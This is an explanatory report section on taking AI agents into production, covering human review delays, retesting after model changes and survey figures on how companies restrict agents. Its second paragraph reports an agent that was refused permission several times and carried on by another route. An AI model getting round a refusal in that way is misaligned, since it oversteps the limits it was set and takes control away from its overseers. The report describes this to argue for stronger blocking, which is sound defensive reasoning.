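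Customers notice the delay that human review adds. If the reviewers work office hours, a refund the agent prepares at 6pm on Friday waits 63 hours until 9am on Monday. The payment tool then has to repeat its checks, because the records may have changed. The law may also set a deadline for connecting customers to a person. From January 1, 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers of automated services to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

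Refusing an agent permission may not stop it. One of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent carried on by another route. If a reviewer rejects a refund, the shop's software should therefore block every form of payment for that claim, including store credit.

### Retesting after changes

An agent may need retesting even after full release. Hsu and colleagues say that a new model version, a new tool, wider access or a weaker control can invalidate earlier evidence. They distinguish changes that require a full retest from those that require only part of one.

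Switching to a better model can break a working agent. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customers' data before replying. Its instructions didn't explicitly require this step, which the old model had inferred from context. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the newer agent then did better with customers. Nubank runs its full set of tests before it changes models.

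The refund agent should go back to replay and shadow running whenever its model changes. If the payment tool changes, the agent should repeat the sandbox tests of that tool and then return to a small share with approval. If an instruction is reworded, a replay is probably enough. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* adds that an agent should return to shadow running if the data it relies on changes, or if it starts taking more actions that the evidence doesn't support.

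The shop may not always know that something has changed, so it can run the same 300 sandbox requests every week and compare the results. If the success rate dropped from 98% to 94%, failures would rise from 6 to 18, which is a large enough change to investigate before customers complain.

### What companies do

Most companies seem to keep their agents at one of the middle stages. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of agents run for at most ten steps before a person steps in, and 47% run for fewer than five. Both figures come from 60 answers, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The survey received 306 responses, and its main results are based on the 86 systems that were in production or pilot use. The researchers also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems.

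The interviewed teams kept their agents reliable mainly by restricting them. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a workflow people had laid out in advance. One agent could write bug reports but not change the live system. Several teams released agents to their own employees first, where mistakes did less harm. Some kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows. The interviews and the survey drew heavily on the researchers' own networks and events. They took place between April and November 2025, so current agents may have more freedom than these figures suggest.

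A more recent survey by the technology publication VentureBeat found companies becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August, 56% of respondents whose companies use autonomous agents either allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or were working towards it, down from 75% in July. Only 32% already allowed such changes in August.

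The fall may be smaller than it looks. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents, and each month's sample was a different self-selected group. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools almost doubled in the same month, from 31% to 59%, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways. Acceptance of automated release was about two-thirds in an earlier round, according to Machine Learning Times, so there was no steady decline. However, the figure also fell among people with the final say over AI purchases, from 88% to 61%.

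The August survey also found that 61% of companies that test before release had seen an agent or other AI feature pass its tests and then fail a customer within the past year. Like the other surveys, it counts companies, not runs, but it suggests that passing internal tests is a poor reason to skip the later stages.

Established firms that use agents for important work usually leave the final decision to people. Lorica reports that engineers at Duke Energy review agents' simulations of the electrical grid, and that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 agents to prepare credit memos but leaves the final analysis to employees. Hsu and colleagues report that each week the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes that agents wrote and people reviewed. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW’s Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off* (2026), agents at the insurance broker WTW pass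 employees' benefit choices to 160 outside vendors, and people sign off.

Agents also do routine work that is easy to check. Unilever has five agents that read, check and enter orders that arrive by email or on paper. PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026) reports that each order used to take 15 to 20 minutes and now takes 90 seconds. About 2 million of the company's 20 million yearly orders arrive by email or on paper, so even a 0.1% error rate would mean 2,000 wrong orders a year. Speed alone is therefore not enough to judge the agents.

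Businesses can now buy refund agents, such as the one in Amazon's customer-service software that PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) describes. A shop that buys one still has to take it through the stages with its own policy, records and customers, because the vendor's results come from other companies' requests. Lorica warns that most published results from agent deployments come from vendors or the companies using the agents.
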